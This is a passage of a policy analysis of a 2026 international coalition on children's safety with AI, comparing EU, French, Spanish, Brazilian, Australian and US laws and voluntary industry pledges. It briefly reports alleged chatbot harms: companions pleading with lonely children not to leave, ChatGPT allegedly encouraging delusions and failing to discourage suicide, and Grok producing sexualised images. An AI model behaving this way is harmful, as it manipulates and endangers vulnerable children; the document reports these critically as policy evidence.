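The survey may have given children some indirect influence, since the UN human rights office helped run it and then joined the coalition. But the declaration only partly matches the children's answers. The coalition's members named manipulation and sexual deepfakes as risks, and many children wanted to ban manipulative design and fake images of people. However, the official summaries do not mention the children's most common worry, fake information, unless "harmful content" includes it. They also omit the second most common worry, the loss of critical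 thinking.

In September, Türk told a meeting of leaders in New York that children are "often the last to be asked for their views", Global Issues reports. This was also true of the coalition his office had joined two months earlier. Its members could still easily do better, because they have promised to develop practical guidance. They could show children a draft, ask what is missing and publish their reasons for rejecting any suggestion.

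## Which rules can governments already enforce?

EU governments can already fine the makers of AI tools that undress people in photos, and Brazil can fine online services that neglect children's safety in their design. Many other rules are not yet enforceable. The EU has postponed its main requirements for AI in schools until December 2027. France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s, and Spain's parliament was still working on its own age limit in late September. Most of these age limits would not apply to chatbots.

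### Bans on particular uses of AI

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

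The ban can also catch companies that never meant to build such a tool, because it covers both systems made for this purpose and systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). A general image generator like Grok could therefore break the law if its safeguards were poor. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards that providers can build in. Companies and regulators will argue about what counts as "reasonable". The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January, so companies must obey the ban before the guidelines are final.

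National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban together. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her can complain to them or go directly to court.

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, and a regulator would first have to find out who runs it.

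Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the EU's ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the sites for Green members of the European Parliament. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to be offline was governed by the law of Estonia, a coalition member.

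One afternoon is too short to judge a law, although the sites had known about the ban since the summer. The Commission is also trying to make the sites harder to find. On the first day it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. This is probably more efficient than pursuing each site, because a new site can appear overnight but most people find apps through the same few companies. Much of the work may fall to Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters. The Irish AI office is only five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU.

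Two older bans in Article 5 of the AI Act also protect children. Since February 2025, companies may not use AI to exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Schools may not use AI to read pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The first ban might apply to an AI companion that begs a lonely 12-year-old not to leave. But a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and the best experiment on such pleading, by De Freitas and colleagues, tested adults.

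### Duties to design safe services

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chatbot rule will help children who mistake a chatbot for a person, but it will do less for teenagers who rely on a companion they already know is a machine.

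The AI Act's toughest design duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include AI that decides which pupils a school admits, marks their work or watches them during exams. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 9 requires them to consider whether the system could harm under-18s.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that delayed them and introduced the nudification ban, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply to AI in education from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, from 2 August 2028.

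Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the amendment, said the delay was about "establishing legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Companies need time to prepare, but until the new dates, the marking software schools buy will not have to meet the high-risk rules.

Even then, the rules will fall short of the precertification that 5Rights Foundation and its allies want. The maker of an exam-marking system will generally assess the system itself before selling it, without an outside body. AI companions are not on the high-risk list, and a homework chatbot usually won't be covered either, unless a school uses it to grade or place pupils.

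Social media feeds face stricter rules. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans them from showing children ads based on profiling, which covers part of the "algorithmic targeting" the coalition's members named as a risk. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the law defines a platform as a service that shares its users' information with the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside Article 28.

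Privacy law can fill some of that gap. Italy, a coalition member, used it against the companion app Replika before the AI Act was adopted. Its data protection authority blocked the app in February 2023, partly because it had no effective age check, and fined the developer €5 million in 2025.

#### Brazil

Brazil has one of the broadest laws of any coalition member. Law 15.211 of 2025, known as the Digital ECA after the country's children's code, took effect in March 2026. It covers digital products and services aimed at children or likely to be used by them. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore fall under it even if its terms of service restrict it to adults.

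Companies must take reasonable steps, from the design stage onwards, to protect children from risks such as sexual exploitation, bullying and encouragement of self-harm. They may not profile children for targeted advertising. Social media accounts of under-16s must be linked to a parent or guardian. Services with content that is illegal for minors cannot rely only on the age users state.

The national data protection agency can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly €8 million) per violation. A company the size of Google would reach the cap well before the 10 per cent limit. The courts can also suspend or ban a service, which a large company is likely to fear more than a fine.

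### Minimum ages

#### Why the French ban failed

The French parliament approved a ban on social media for under-15s in the summer of 2026. Two groups of deputies then referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. The Council found the ban unconstitutional in its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), published on 14 August.

The Council began from freedom of expression, which in its view includes the freedom to use online services. Parliament may limit this freedom for children, and the Council accepted that addiction, isolation, harassment and pornography were good reasons to do so. But any limit has to be necessary, suitable and proportionate. The Council decided that this one was not, for two reasons:

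- **It covered too many services.** The ban took no account of what a service offered, how dangerous it was or what protections it had. Online encyclopedias were exempt, but many hobby forums, mutual-help sites and games with social features were not.
- **It treated all under-15s alike.** Nobody had to consider a child's age, maturity or family situation, and parents had no power to lift the ban or allow a particular service.

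The Council also raised a privacy problem. A ban on under-15s means everyone else, including adults, must prove their age, and parliament had set no conditions or limits for those checks.

The government had reason to expect this, because a committee of the Sénat, the upper house, and the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser, had both warned that a flat ban might be unconstitutional. Legislators also had to avoid breaching EU law, and one told the Sénat that they had been forced to steer between the two risks.

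The ruling does not prohibit every age limit. A new French law could apply only to services with proven risks, give parents a role and set rules for age checks. The Council did not examine the rest of the original law, which also bans mobile phones in upper secondary schools. The decision is also unlikely to stop EU-wide limits, according to the lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action*.

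#### Spain's bill

Spain's proposal would meet some of the French objections. The governing parties' amendment would bar under-16s only from social networks that include content harmful to children, though headlines describe it as a ban for under-16s. A platform would have to show Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, that it does not use addictive design, protects privacy, keeps children away from harmful content and offers effective tools against unwanted contact. Under-16s could then use platforms authorised by the CNMC with a parent's permission, according to Europa Press' *La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (2026).

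This is close to precertification, since the company has to prove its case and the regulator can refuse. It also distinguishes between services, as the French Council wanted. Parents would have less power than the Council intended, because they could block an authorised platform but not allow one the CNMC had rejected.

None of this is enforceable yet, although Spain led the coalition and its ministers had been promoting the law abroad. At the end of September, a group of legislators was still preparing the final text and planned to continue "in the coming weeks", according to Europa Press' *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales continuará* (2026). Cuéllar del Rey's *¿Cuándo se aprobará en España la restricción de las redes sociales* (2026) explains that even after parliament passes the bill, the government will need to issue a regulation to put it into practice.

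#### The EU's proposal

On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an EU-wide plan that would ban under-13s from social media and give children aged 13 and 14 parent-supervised "mini accounts". Platforms would have to offer a safe design for users aged 15 to 18. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, adds that 13- and 14-year-olds would get an hour a day, AI chatbots would be switched off for minors, and fines could reach 6 per cent of turnover.

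The chatbot rule would affect AI more directly than anything else in the plan. If it covered general-purpose assistants as well as the chatbots inside social media apps, it would also stop 16-year-olds from using those assistants for homework. The Scientific Panel has warned against cutting minors off from all generative AI. *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (McNeil and Chan, 2026) reports that member states still have to debate and vote on the proposal, which could take years.

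#### Age limits and chatbots

Most of these limits cover services where users meet other users. The French ban applied to platforms where people connect, share content and discover each other. Under it, a 13-year-old could not have opened an Instagram account but could have kept talking to a standalone AI companion.

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, including chatbots. But a parent who has never tried a chatbot may not know what they are agreeing to.

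Governments outside the coalition disagree about age limits too. Chile's lower house approved a social media ban for under-14s in November and sent it to the Senate (Puranoticia, *Cámara aprueba y despacha al Senado proyecto que prohíbe el registro*, 2026). A month earlier, a Mexican Senate committee rejected a ban for under-15s and chose broader regulation that would not cancel children's accounts (Tribuna, *Comisión del Senado desecha prohibición de redes sociales a menores*, 2026).

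### The dispute over age limits

Supporters argue that governments gave social media companies years to protect children and that the companies failed. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called social networks "a failed state in which laws are ignored", according to Bloomberg's *Spain to Ban Children From Platforms Like Grok, TikTok* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen unveils new EU law on child online safety* (2026) reports that von der Leyen cited a survey in which 92 per cent of Europeans wanted more done to protect children online. The survey shows strong demand for action, but not necessarily for a ban.

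McNeil and Chan point out that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok already prohibit under-13s, and that authorities accuse the companies of failing to keep them out. Supporters can take this as proof that only the law will make companies enforce an age limit. It also shows that merely stating an age limit does not keep children away.

Critics say a ban doesn't change the product. Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights group EDRi told the Associated Press that von der Leyen's plan "merely delays" children's exposure to harm, and that platforms would target them as soon as they passed the age limit.

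Before making its proposal, the EU sought expert advice from the Commission's special panel on child safety online, led by Maria Melchior and Jörg Fegert. The panel consulted specialists and young people and reported in July. It wanted providers to prove that their services were safe and suitable for all minors, and its recommendations covered AI systems and video games as well as social media. The panel also said that any age restriction should be proportionate and respect children's rights.

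More than 140 organisations and experts wrote to von der Leyen in September to support that approach. The letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), asks the EU to set minimum safety standards for each age group. Companies would have to show they met the standards before launching or updating a service, and independent auditors would check compliance afterwards. Authorities could shut a company out of the market or hold it directly liable for harm to children.

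The signatories accept "proportionate age restrictions" alongside safer design, and they want companies to keep risky features from younger users. They object to what Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs 5Rights, calls "quick-fix bans on kids" in 5Rights Foundation's *Regulate tech, not kids, say 140+ organisations and experts* (2026). They also want one European system and no national laws that would undermine it. Spain's bill puts the burden of proof where the signatories want it, but could conflict with this last aim because it would apply in only one country.

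Much of the disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. Spain's youth minister, Sira Rego, told Europa Press that she prefers to talk about regulation rather than prohibition, but that access has to be stricter "while all this gets sorted out". A temporary limit makes sense if regulators are working on the product rules. The danger is that a government will pass the ban, declare the problem solved and never get to the product rules, which are harder.

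#### What the companies say

Technology companies have been lobbying as well. CCIA, a trade association for communications and technology firms, released its *Joint Statement on Minor Protection* on 15 September, the day before von der Leyen's speech. In the United States, CCIA and another industry group, NetChoice, sued over Florida's social media limits for younger teenagers, which they say violate free speech.

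YouTube argued that Australia's ban would make children less safe, since they could still watch videos without an account but would lose the parental controls that come with one. The argument has some merit, though YouTube could also make the version without an account safer. Meta wants app stores to check ages, which would save parents from proving a child's age to every app. This would also shift much of the cost and the blame to Apple and Google.

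The companies may be right about privacy and free speech, even though they have an interest in keeping young users. The French Council, which had no commercial interest, raised both concerns too.

#### What has happened in Australia

Australia has the longest experience with a national ban. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can ask a court to fine a company up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

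In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is a large effect for a few weeks, and it shows that companies can find many young users when the law requires it. But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the total must include several accounts for some children, along with unused accounts and probably some that belonged to adults. The total also doesn't show how many children opened a new account with a false age.

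The ban is meant to protect children, and the number of accounts removed does not show whether it does. To find out whether children sleep better or feel less anxious, researchers would have to follow them for longer and compare them with similar children elsewhere. They would also need to check what the children used instead. If a lonely 14-year-old swapped Instagram for an AI companion, her removed account would still count as a success. The age limit does not cover standalone chatbots, although separate Australian codes have required AI companions to keep sexual and self-harm content from minors since March 2026.

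### Liability for harm

A regulator's fine goes to the state. Liability can also compensate the child, and it can apply where no regulator has acted.

In the United States, which has no federal law on AI companions, disputes are now mainly being fought in court. After Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

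OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. A family that sues over a death usually has to prove that the chatbot helped cause it. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public may have an easier task, because it can compare the company's advertising with what the company knew.

California has made it easier to sue over AI companions. Its law SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can claim at least 1,000 dollars per violation. But the extra duties for minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, so a company that avoids learning it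 has fewer duties. Three hours is also a long time for a 13-year-old to use a chatbot before being reminded to take a break.

The EU is also about to make compensation easier to get. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, which matters when only the company has a full record of a conversation.

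Spain's bill would go further by making it a crime for platforms to use algorithms to amplify harmful material such as child sexual abuse content, sexual deepfakes or encouragement of suicide. Executives who knew about this and did nothing would be personally liable. The threat of a criminal record may deter executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. But prosecutors would have to prove what an executive knew, which could encourage executives to avoid finding out what their platforms amplify.

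### What each law can enforce

The table compares these laws with the coalition's promise of safe systems and the four risks in its founding declaration. None of the laws in the table gives children a say in how companies design AI, although that was the members' most strongly worded promise. The September letter to von der Leyen proposed an expert board that would include children and young people, but the EU has not created one.

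| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Coalition aim it supports | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Applies | Stopping sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | National authorities, AI Office, courts | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Safe systems in schools and some products | Mainly national authorities, once they apply | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
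| EU Digital Services Act | Applies | Less harmful content and targeting on platforms | Commission and national regulators | 6% of turnover |
| EU under-13 plan | Proposed | Safer social media, with chatbots off for minors | Not settled | 6% of turnover |
| French under-15 ban | Struck down | None | Nobody | None |
| Spanish under-16 bill | In committee at the end of September | Less manipulation and harmful content | CNMC and criminal courts | Includes criminal liability for executives |
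| Brazil's Digital ECA | Applies | Safe design, with no profiling for advertising | Data protection agency and courts | 10% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation; suspension or ban |
| Australian under-16 ban (non-member) | Applies | Less exposure to harmful content on social media | eSafety Commissioner, through the courts | 49.5 million Australian dollars |
| California's SB 243 (non-member) | Applies | Safer AI companions | Injured users, through the courts | No fixed maximum; at least 1,000 dollars per violation |

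## Can a voluntary coalition change what governments and companies do?

The coalition has no legal powers, and none of the laws that governments can now enforce came from it. Most of those laws are older than the coalition. In its first five months, its leaders met in New York, and France published a charter in its name, but no member appears to have changed a law, contract or product because of the coalition. It could still have an effect, most plausibly by agreeing on a safety test that governments later write into laws and contracts. The November charter is the first sign that it might do this.

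### The meeting in New York

On 22 September, leaders met at UN headquarters to discuss protecting children in the age of AI. Global Issues reports that Macron, Sánchez, Albanese and Kenya's president, William Ruto, co-chaired the meeting, which built on the July launch. It listed 17 countries as coalition members, the same number UN News gave in July, so the coalition did not appear to have grown.

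Macron made the most far-reaching proposal. According to La Prensa, he said that no AI model should reach children by default until it had been tested, evaluated and authorised. Requiring authorisation goes further than anything in the summaries of the founding declaration and is close to the precertification that campaigners had demanded in July. He does not seem to have said who would authorise the models.

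Sánchez wanted a compulsory minimum age for chatbots, which would go further than his own government's bill setting an age limit for social networks. Albanese argued for strong age checks and said he had pressed technology executives, including former Apple chief executive Tim Cook, on accountability. OpenAI's Lehane supported strict age controls, limits on use and products adapted to teenagers, such as the company's "Chat for Teens". La Prensa does not list outside approval before release among the measures he supported.

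A minimum age of 16 would keep a 13-year-old away from every chatbot, including a well-tested maths tutor. Macron's rule would let her use the tutor but not an untested companion chatbot. The leaders did not choose between the two proposals, and neither news account reports an agreed text. Macron suggested that they meet again at the Paris Peace Forum in November to work out a common method, a process and funding.

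He was also more certain of the harm than researchers are. He blamed social media, "with absolute clarity", for an epidemic of mental health problems and obesity among young people. He told the audience that all their children who used messaging services were talking to chatbots that imitate friends. That is an exaggeration, since most children in UNICEF's ten-country survey had never used AI, though many messaging apps have added chatbots since then. Leaders who overstate the evidence make it easier for companies to dismiss solid evidence, such as that on sexual images.

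### The November charter

On 10 November the Élysée, the French president's office, published the charter of commitments on safer AI for children. It opens with common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. One annex covers how to organise a research programme, and the other covers evaluation methods and how to communicate the results.

This answers part of Macron's September proposal. An agreed method for evaluating chatbots would help almost every member, since few could develop their own method. But none of the charter's headings concerns authorisation or enforcement. A company could take part in the research, get a poor result and still sell the product.

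Loupia (2026) reported in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to the charter that day. If both did, they would be the first companies known to have promised anything under the coalition's name. A committee of experts was also due to give Macron its recommendations. A law based on his call to ban AI that puts children at risk would need to define how much risk is too much, since even a good tutor sometimes gives a wrong answer.

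Other texts competed with the charter for attention. The forum's first Child Summit was to launch three initiatives, on subjects including new technologies and cuts in development aid, according to PMNCH's *Child Summit (Paris Peace Forum)* (2026), a notice from a global partnership for maternal and child health. UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, asked leaders there to make the Children First Declaration "more than a statement of intent". Russell (2026), in *Unicef Executive Director Catherine Russell Remarks At the Paris Peace Forum*, also called for AI that is safe by design, with strong privacy protections, age-appropriate safeguards and assessments of its impact on children's rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child had asked for much the same in 2021.

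Some of what the members promised in July has yet to appear. Neither the founders nor the UN agencies seem to have published the practical guidance, set up working groups or a secretariat, or announced a budget. Macron had put funding on the agenda for Paris, but France does not appear to have named a sum. Five months is a short time for international guidance, and the Committee took about two years to write General comment No. 25. A work plan with dates would take much less time, but the members do not seem to have published one.

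### How could it make a difference?

The coalition's members could start by sharing evidence. Estonia, a member, is giving schools across the country access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* describes work with Stanford and Estonian researchers to study the effects. If the researchers tested pupils without AI some months later, as the trial in Türkiye suggests they should, a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia could consult the results before signing its own contract. The researchers would need to publish disappointing results too, and other members would have reason to ask how much say OpenAI had over the study. The charter's research programme is the best sign so far that members intend to do such research together.

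Laws can also adopt voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as a non-binding text from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Spain may soon need such a standard. If its bill passes, the competition regulator will have to decide whether a platform uses addictive design, and companies will dispute any test it invents on its own. A test that Brazil, Japan and France also used would be harder to challenge.

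For that to happen, the charter's evaluation methods would have to go well beyond a list of principles and specify how many conversations to test, in which languages and for which ages, and how many failures are too many. A government would then have to require the test by law, which none appears to have done yet. There is some demand for such testing outside the coalition. Participants in the policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally agreed that independent evaluation should extend beyond national AI safety institutes.

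Governments could act faster through purchasing, since a ministry can put conditions in a contract without waiting for parliament. A company that sells school chatbots has little reason to redesign one for Luxembourg alone. But Brazil and Indonesia each have tens of millions of pupils, so if all three ministries demanded the same test results, few suppliers would ignore them. This would improve only the products that states buy, not the AI companions that teenagers choose for themselves. The members have not announced any joint purchasing rules.

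The members could also press companies directly. In January 2026 Indonesia, now a member, blocked Grok, and India warned X that it could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. X restricted the undressing feature that month, which suggests that a few large countries can get a product changed quickly, even if the change is incomplete. The ten EU members already have the Commission to act for them, so a joint demand would most help countries such as Kenya and El Salvador, which few companies would fear on their own. For the demand to be credible, the members would have to publish the fault they had found, set a deadline for fixing it and agree on what they would do if the company refused. They do not appear to have made such a demand of any company.

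The last route is through UN talks. The coalition's 18 states are fewer than a tenth of the UN's 193 members, but they agreed in July to take their work to the next Global Dialogue. If they all approved a short proposal before May 2027, it could influence the "common understandings" that the co-chairs must seek. Without one, each delegation would probably speak about children separately. No joint proposal seems to have appeared yet, though five months remain.

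Even if members pass better laws, it will be hard to tell whether the coalition caused them, because governments that already cared about this subject were the most likely to join. Spain was working on its age limit before July, and Brazil's law had been in force for months by then. Australia has gone further than most members without joining.

Kenya is a fairer test. It chaired the launch with France and Spain. The coalition members' firmest promise was to consult children, but in August Dittmer and colleagues wrote that Kenya's AI bill had no mechanism for doing so. If Kenyan legislators add one and cite the founding declaration as the reason, that would be good evidence that membership had changed the bill.

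### Two earlier coalitions

WeProtect Global Alliance is the closest long-running equivalent to the Coalition. It grew out of a 2014 British government initiative against the sexual exploitation of children online. About 100 governments now belong to it, along with companies, charities and international bodies. Its best-known product is the Model National Response, which governments can use to see what they lack. It lists what a country needs to deal with this abuse, such as specialised police, a reporting hotline and support for victims.

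The alliance cannot make a government act on its findings. Sappal (2026), who works for the alliance, describes it in *Three lessons from Geneva Digital Week on building a responsible AI future* as an "independent global convener and enabler" that brings others together around shared evidence and practical frameworks. The alliance plans an event with the Council of Europe in June 2027 on new technologies and child sexual exploitation. Sappal also lists several milestones from the week the coalition launched in Geneva, but not the launch itself. The omission may be an oversight, but it suggests that the two groups were not working closely together.

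There is no convincing estimate of how many children the WeProtect alliance has protected, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Counting the countries that have a hotline shows whether they followed the alliance's advice, but not whether fewer children were abused. Reports of abuse material are no better as a measure, because a successful alliance could increase them. The main American reporting centre received about 1 million reports in 2014 and more than 36 million in 2023, partly because companies were looking harder.

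WeProtect chose a narrow subject on which nearly every government agrees, and it produced a tool that officials could use. The 2026 coalition covers subjects ranging from deepfakes to children's participation, and its members disagree on basic questions, such as whether a 14-year-old should use a chatbot. It may find it easier to follow WeProtect's example and start with one problem, such as sexual images of children.

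A more recent comparison is the children's AI coalition from the Paris summit of February 2025, now called iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every Child). According to Media India's *Paris Peace Forum launches AI Coalition for Child Development* (2025), its founders wanted to develop shared guidelines for AI products that children use, encourage long-term research into how these products affect children's development, and teach parents, educators and policymakers about AI. Its supporters included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the British children's charity NSPCC and WeProtect. UNICEF and UNESCO, which later joined the 2026 coalition, were also associated with it.

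Most of iRAISE's visible work so far consists of meetings and texts. It featured in a session with French and Indian officials at the AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Chappaz, who opened the coalition's launch five months later, took part in the session. iRAISE's organisers also held a panel at the summit on "a pact between tech giants and the next generation", according to Paris Peace Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, iRAISE launched the manifesto by 95 young people, in writing and as a video in which they address decision-makers, Media India Group reports.

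None of these accounts reports that a company changed a product or that a harm became less common. But iRAISE may have influenced the charter that France published at the November forum. The Paris Peace Forum said in June that the group's work would feed into that event, and the charter also centres on research. OpenAI and Anthropic, both due to commit to the charter, had backed iRAISE from the start. If iRAISE helped to prepare it, the charter is the group's most important result so far, though it is also voluntary.

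### The general AI pledges of late 2026

Companies signed several broader commitments on AI in autumn 2026. The day before the children's charter, ten companies and six countries backed a declaration on the most advanced models. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by committing policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. Neither its introduction nor that first commitment mentions children.

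*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits for risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak. Of the six countries, France, Canada and the Netherlands are also in the children's coalition. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any specialist maker of AI companions.

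In early December, Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that developers promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. None of the principles LaCasse describes is specific to children, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

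The White House has had its own agreement with the leading AI companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, since September. In December, the White House AI task force added deadlines. Companies must have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

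| Commitment | Companies | Children | How anyone would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's charter, 10 November | OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit | Its whole subject | Evaluation methods in an annex, with no heading on enforcement |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | Not in its introduction or first commitment | Outside testing, with no shared risk limits |
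| Dumfries House Principles, December | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | No specific principle reported | No known method |
| White House Joint Commitment, September | Leading AI companies | No specific commitment reported | Dated tasks and review committees, with no known penalty |

General pledges can still help children indirectly, because an outside evaluator who already has access to a company's model could add tests with simulated teenagers at little extra cost. But a model can pass tests for shutdown mechanisms or cyberattacks and still encourage a 15-year-old to starve herself. Evaluators have little reason to run child safety tests unless someone asks for them.

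The American agreement also shows that a voluntary commitment can have deadlines. On 1 February, a journalist will be able to ask each company whether it has set up its committee. The coalition's members set no dates, so their progress is harder to check. They could add deadlines without negotiating a treaty. For example, each government could promise that before the Global Dialogue in May it will publish a list of the AI products in its state schools and the test results for each one.

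### Are voluntary commitments enough?

Türk told the New York meeting that "Voluntary commitments are not enough". According to Global Issues, he wanted companies to assess human rights risks before releasing a product, be open about how it works and accept independent oversight instead of policing themselves. He thought governments had to do more than encourage good behaviour. He was not attacking the coalition, which his office had joined.

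The main reason to agree with him is that a child's interests and a company's income can conflict. 5Rights and the other campaigners argue that companies too often put income first. A company will readily replace a dead helpline number, because the fault is embarrassing and the repair costs almost nothing. It has less reason to make its companion app easier to leave if it earns money from long conversations. A pledge is therefore likely to work best for cheap repairs and worst for changes that reduce revenue.

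Voluntary schemes also tend to attract companies that already have teams working on safety, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sign many of these texts. The people who run nudification sites will not sign a charter. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported the 2024 principles against AI-generated abuse material, but xAI does not appear to have signed, and its chatbot later produced sexualised images in huge numbers. Only a law can constrain a company that does not care about its reputation, and a regulator has to find the company before it can enforce that law.

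Supporters of the coalition can answer that laws are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for AI in schools will not apply until December 2027, more than six years later. Eighteen governments approved a common text in July without waiting for the other 175 UN members, as Baerbock had urged. A binding agreement among all UN members would take years and might be weaker than Brazil's existing rules.

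Laws can fail too. France's Constitutional Council struck down the country's age limit before it took effect, and most of the leading nudification sites were still online on the day the EU banned them. Voluntary cooperation could improve the next laws by supplying tests and evidence that legislators lacked.

But this defence of voluntary work as preparation for law depends on the law arriving. Signing a pledge is quick, but children don't benefit until someone changes a product. A government could also use its membership to deflect criticism for not legislating. There is little sign of this in the founding countries, since Spain is still pursuing its bill and Macron has asked for bans. The risk is greater in member countries with no such law in progress, where voters may assume that the coalition is dealing with the problem.

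### The missing AI powers

The absence of the United States and China limits the coalition more in some areas than in others. Members can regulate the American chatbots their children use, but they will find it harder than an American regulator would to get the companies' internal records, such as safety test results.

The American government does accept some joint texts about children. Three weeks before the launch, digital ministers from the G7 (2026), which includes the United States, agreed on principles for a safer digital space for minors. They presented the principles as a guide that would balance safety with privacy and freedom of expression. Trump objects to what he calls "globalist" regulation, so his government might accept practical cooperation, such as a shared method for testing how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers, even if it would refuse the same cooperation as part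 of a UN regulatory scheme.

China is less likely to follow a standard written by a group led from Europe. Tanner and colleagues report that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If it succeeds, a company that sells talking toys worldwide could face different expectations in Paris and Beijing. The coalition could reduce that risk by inviting Chinese researchers to work on the tests, even if their government never joins.

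### Too many initiatives

A ministry that wants to protect children from AI now has many texts to read. Besides iRAISE, the G7 principles, the coalition's declaration and charter, and Guterres's pledge, these include the Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a declaration from a meeting at the Vatican. Its supporters, including Common Sense Media and Child Helpline International, describe it as "a call to conscience and to action". OpenAI has also proposed creating an international institute for youth AI safety or giving an existing national one a global role.

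Some overlap is harmless, because different groups can persuade different people. A bishop may listen to the Vatican text and an engineer to OpenAI's. But every initiative needs meetings that the same officials and campaigners have to attend. France can send someone to all of them, but Togo, which backed iRAISE, probably cannot. A company can also choose the least demanding pledge and tell parents that it has signed up to protect children.

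Unlike most of the other groups, the coalition has members that can pass laws. It would waste that advantage by writing more principles. iRAISE has links with researchers and companies, WeProtect has long experience with abuse material, and the Youth AI Safety Institute already tests products. The governments could take the best test that any of these groups produces and require companies to pass it. They would have to agree on which test to use, and so far they have not said who would choose it.
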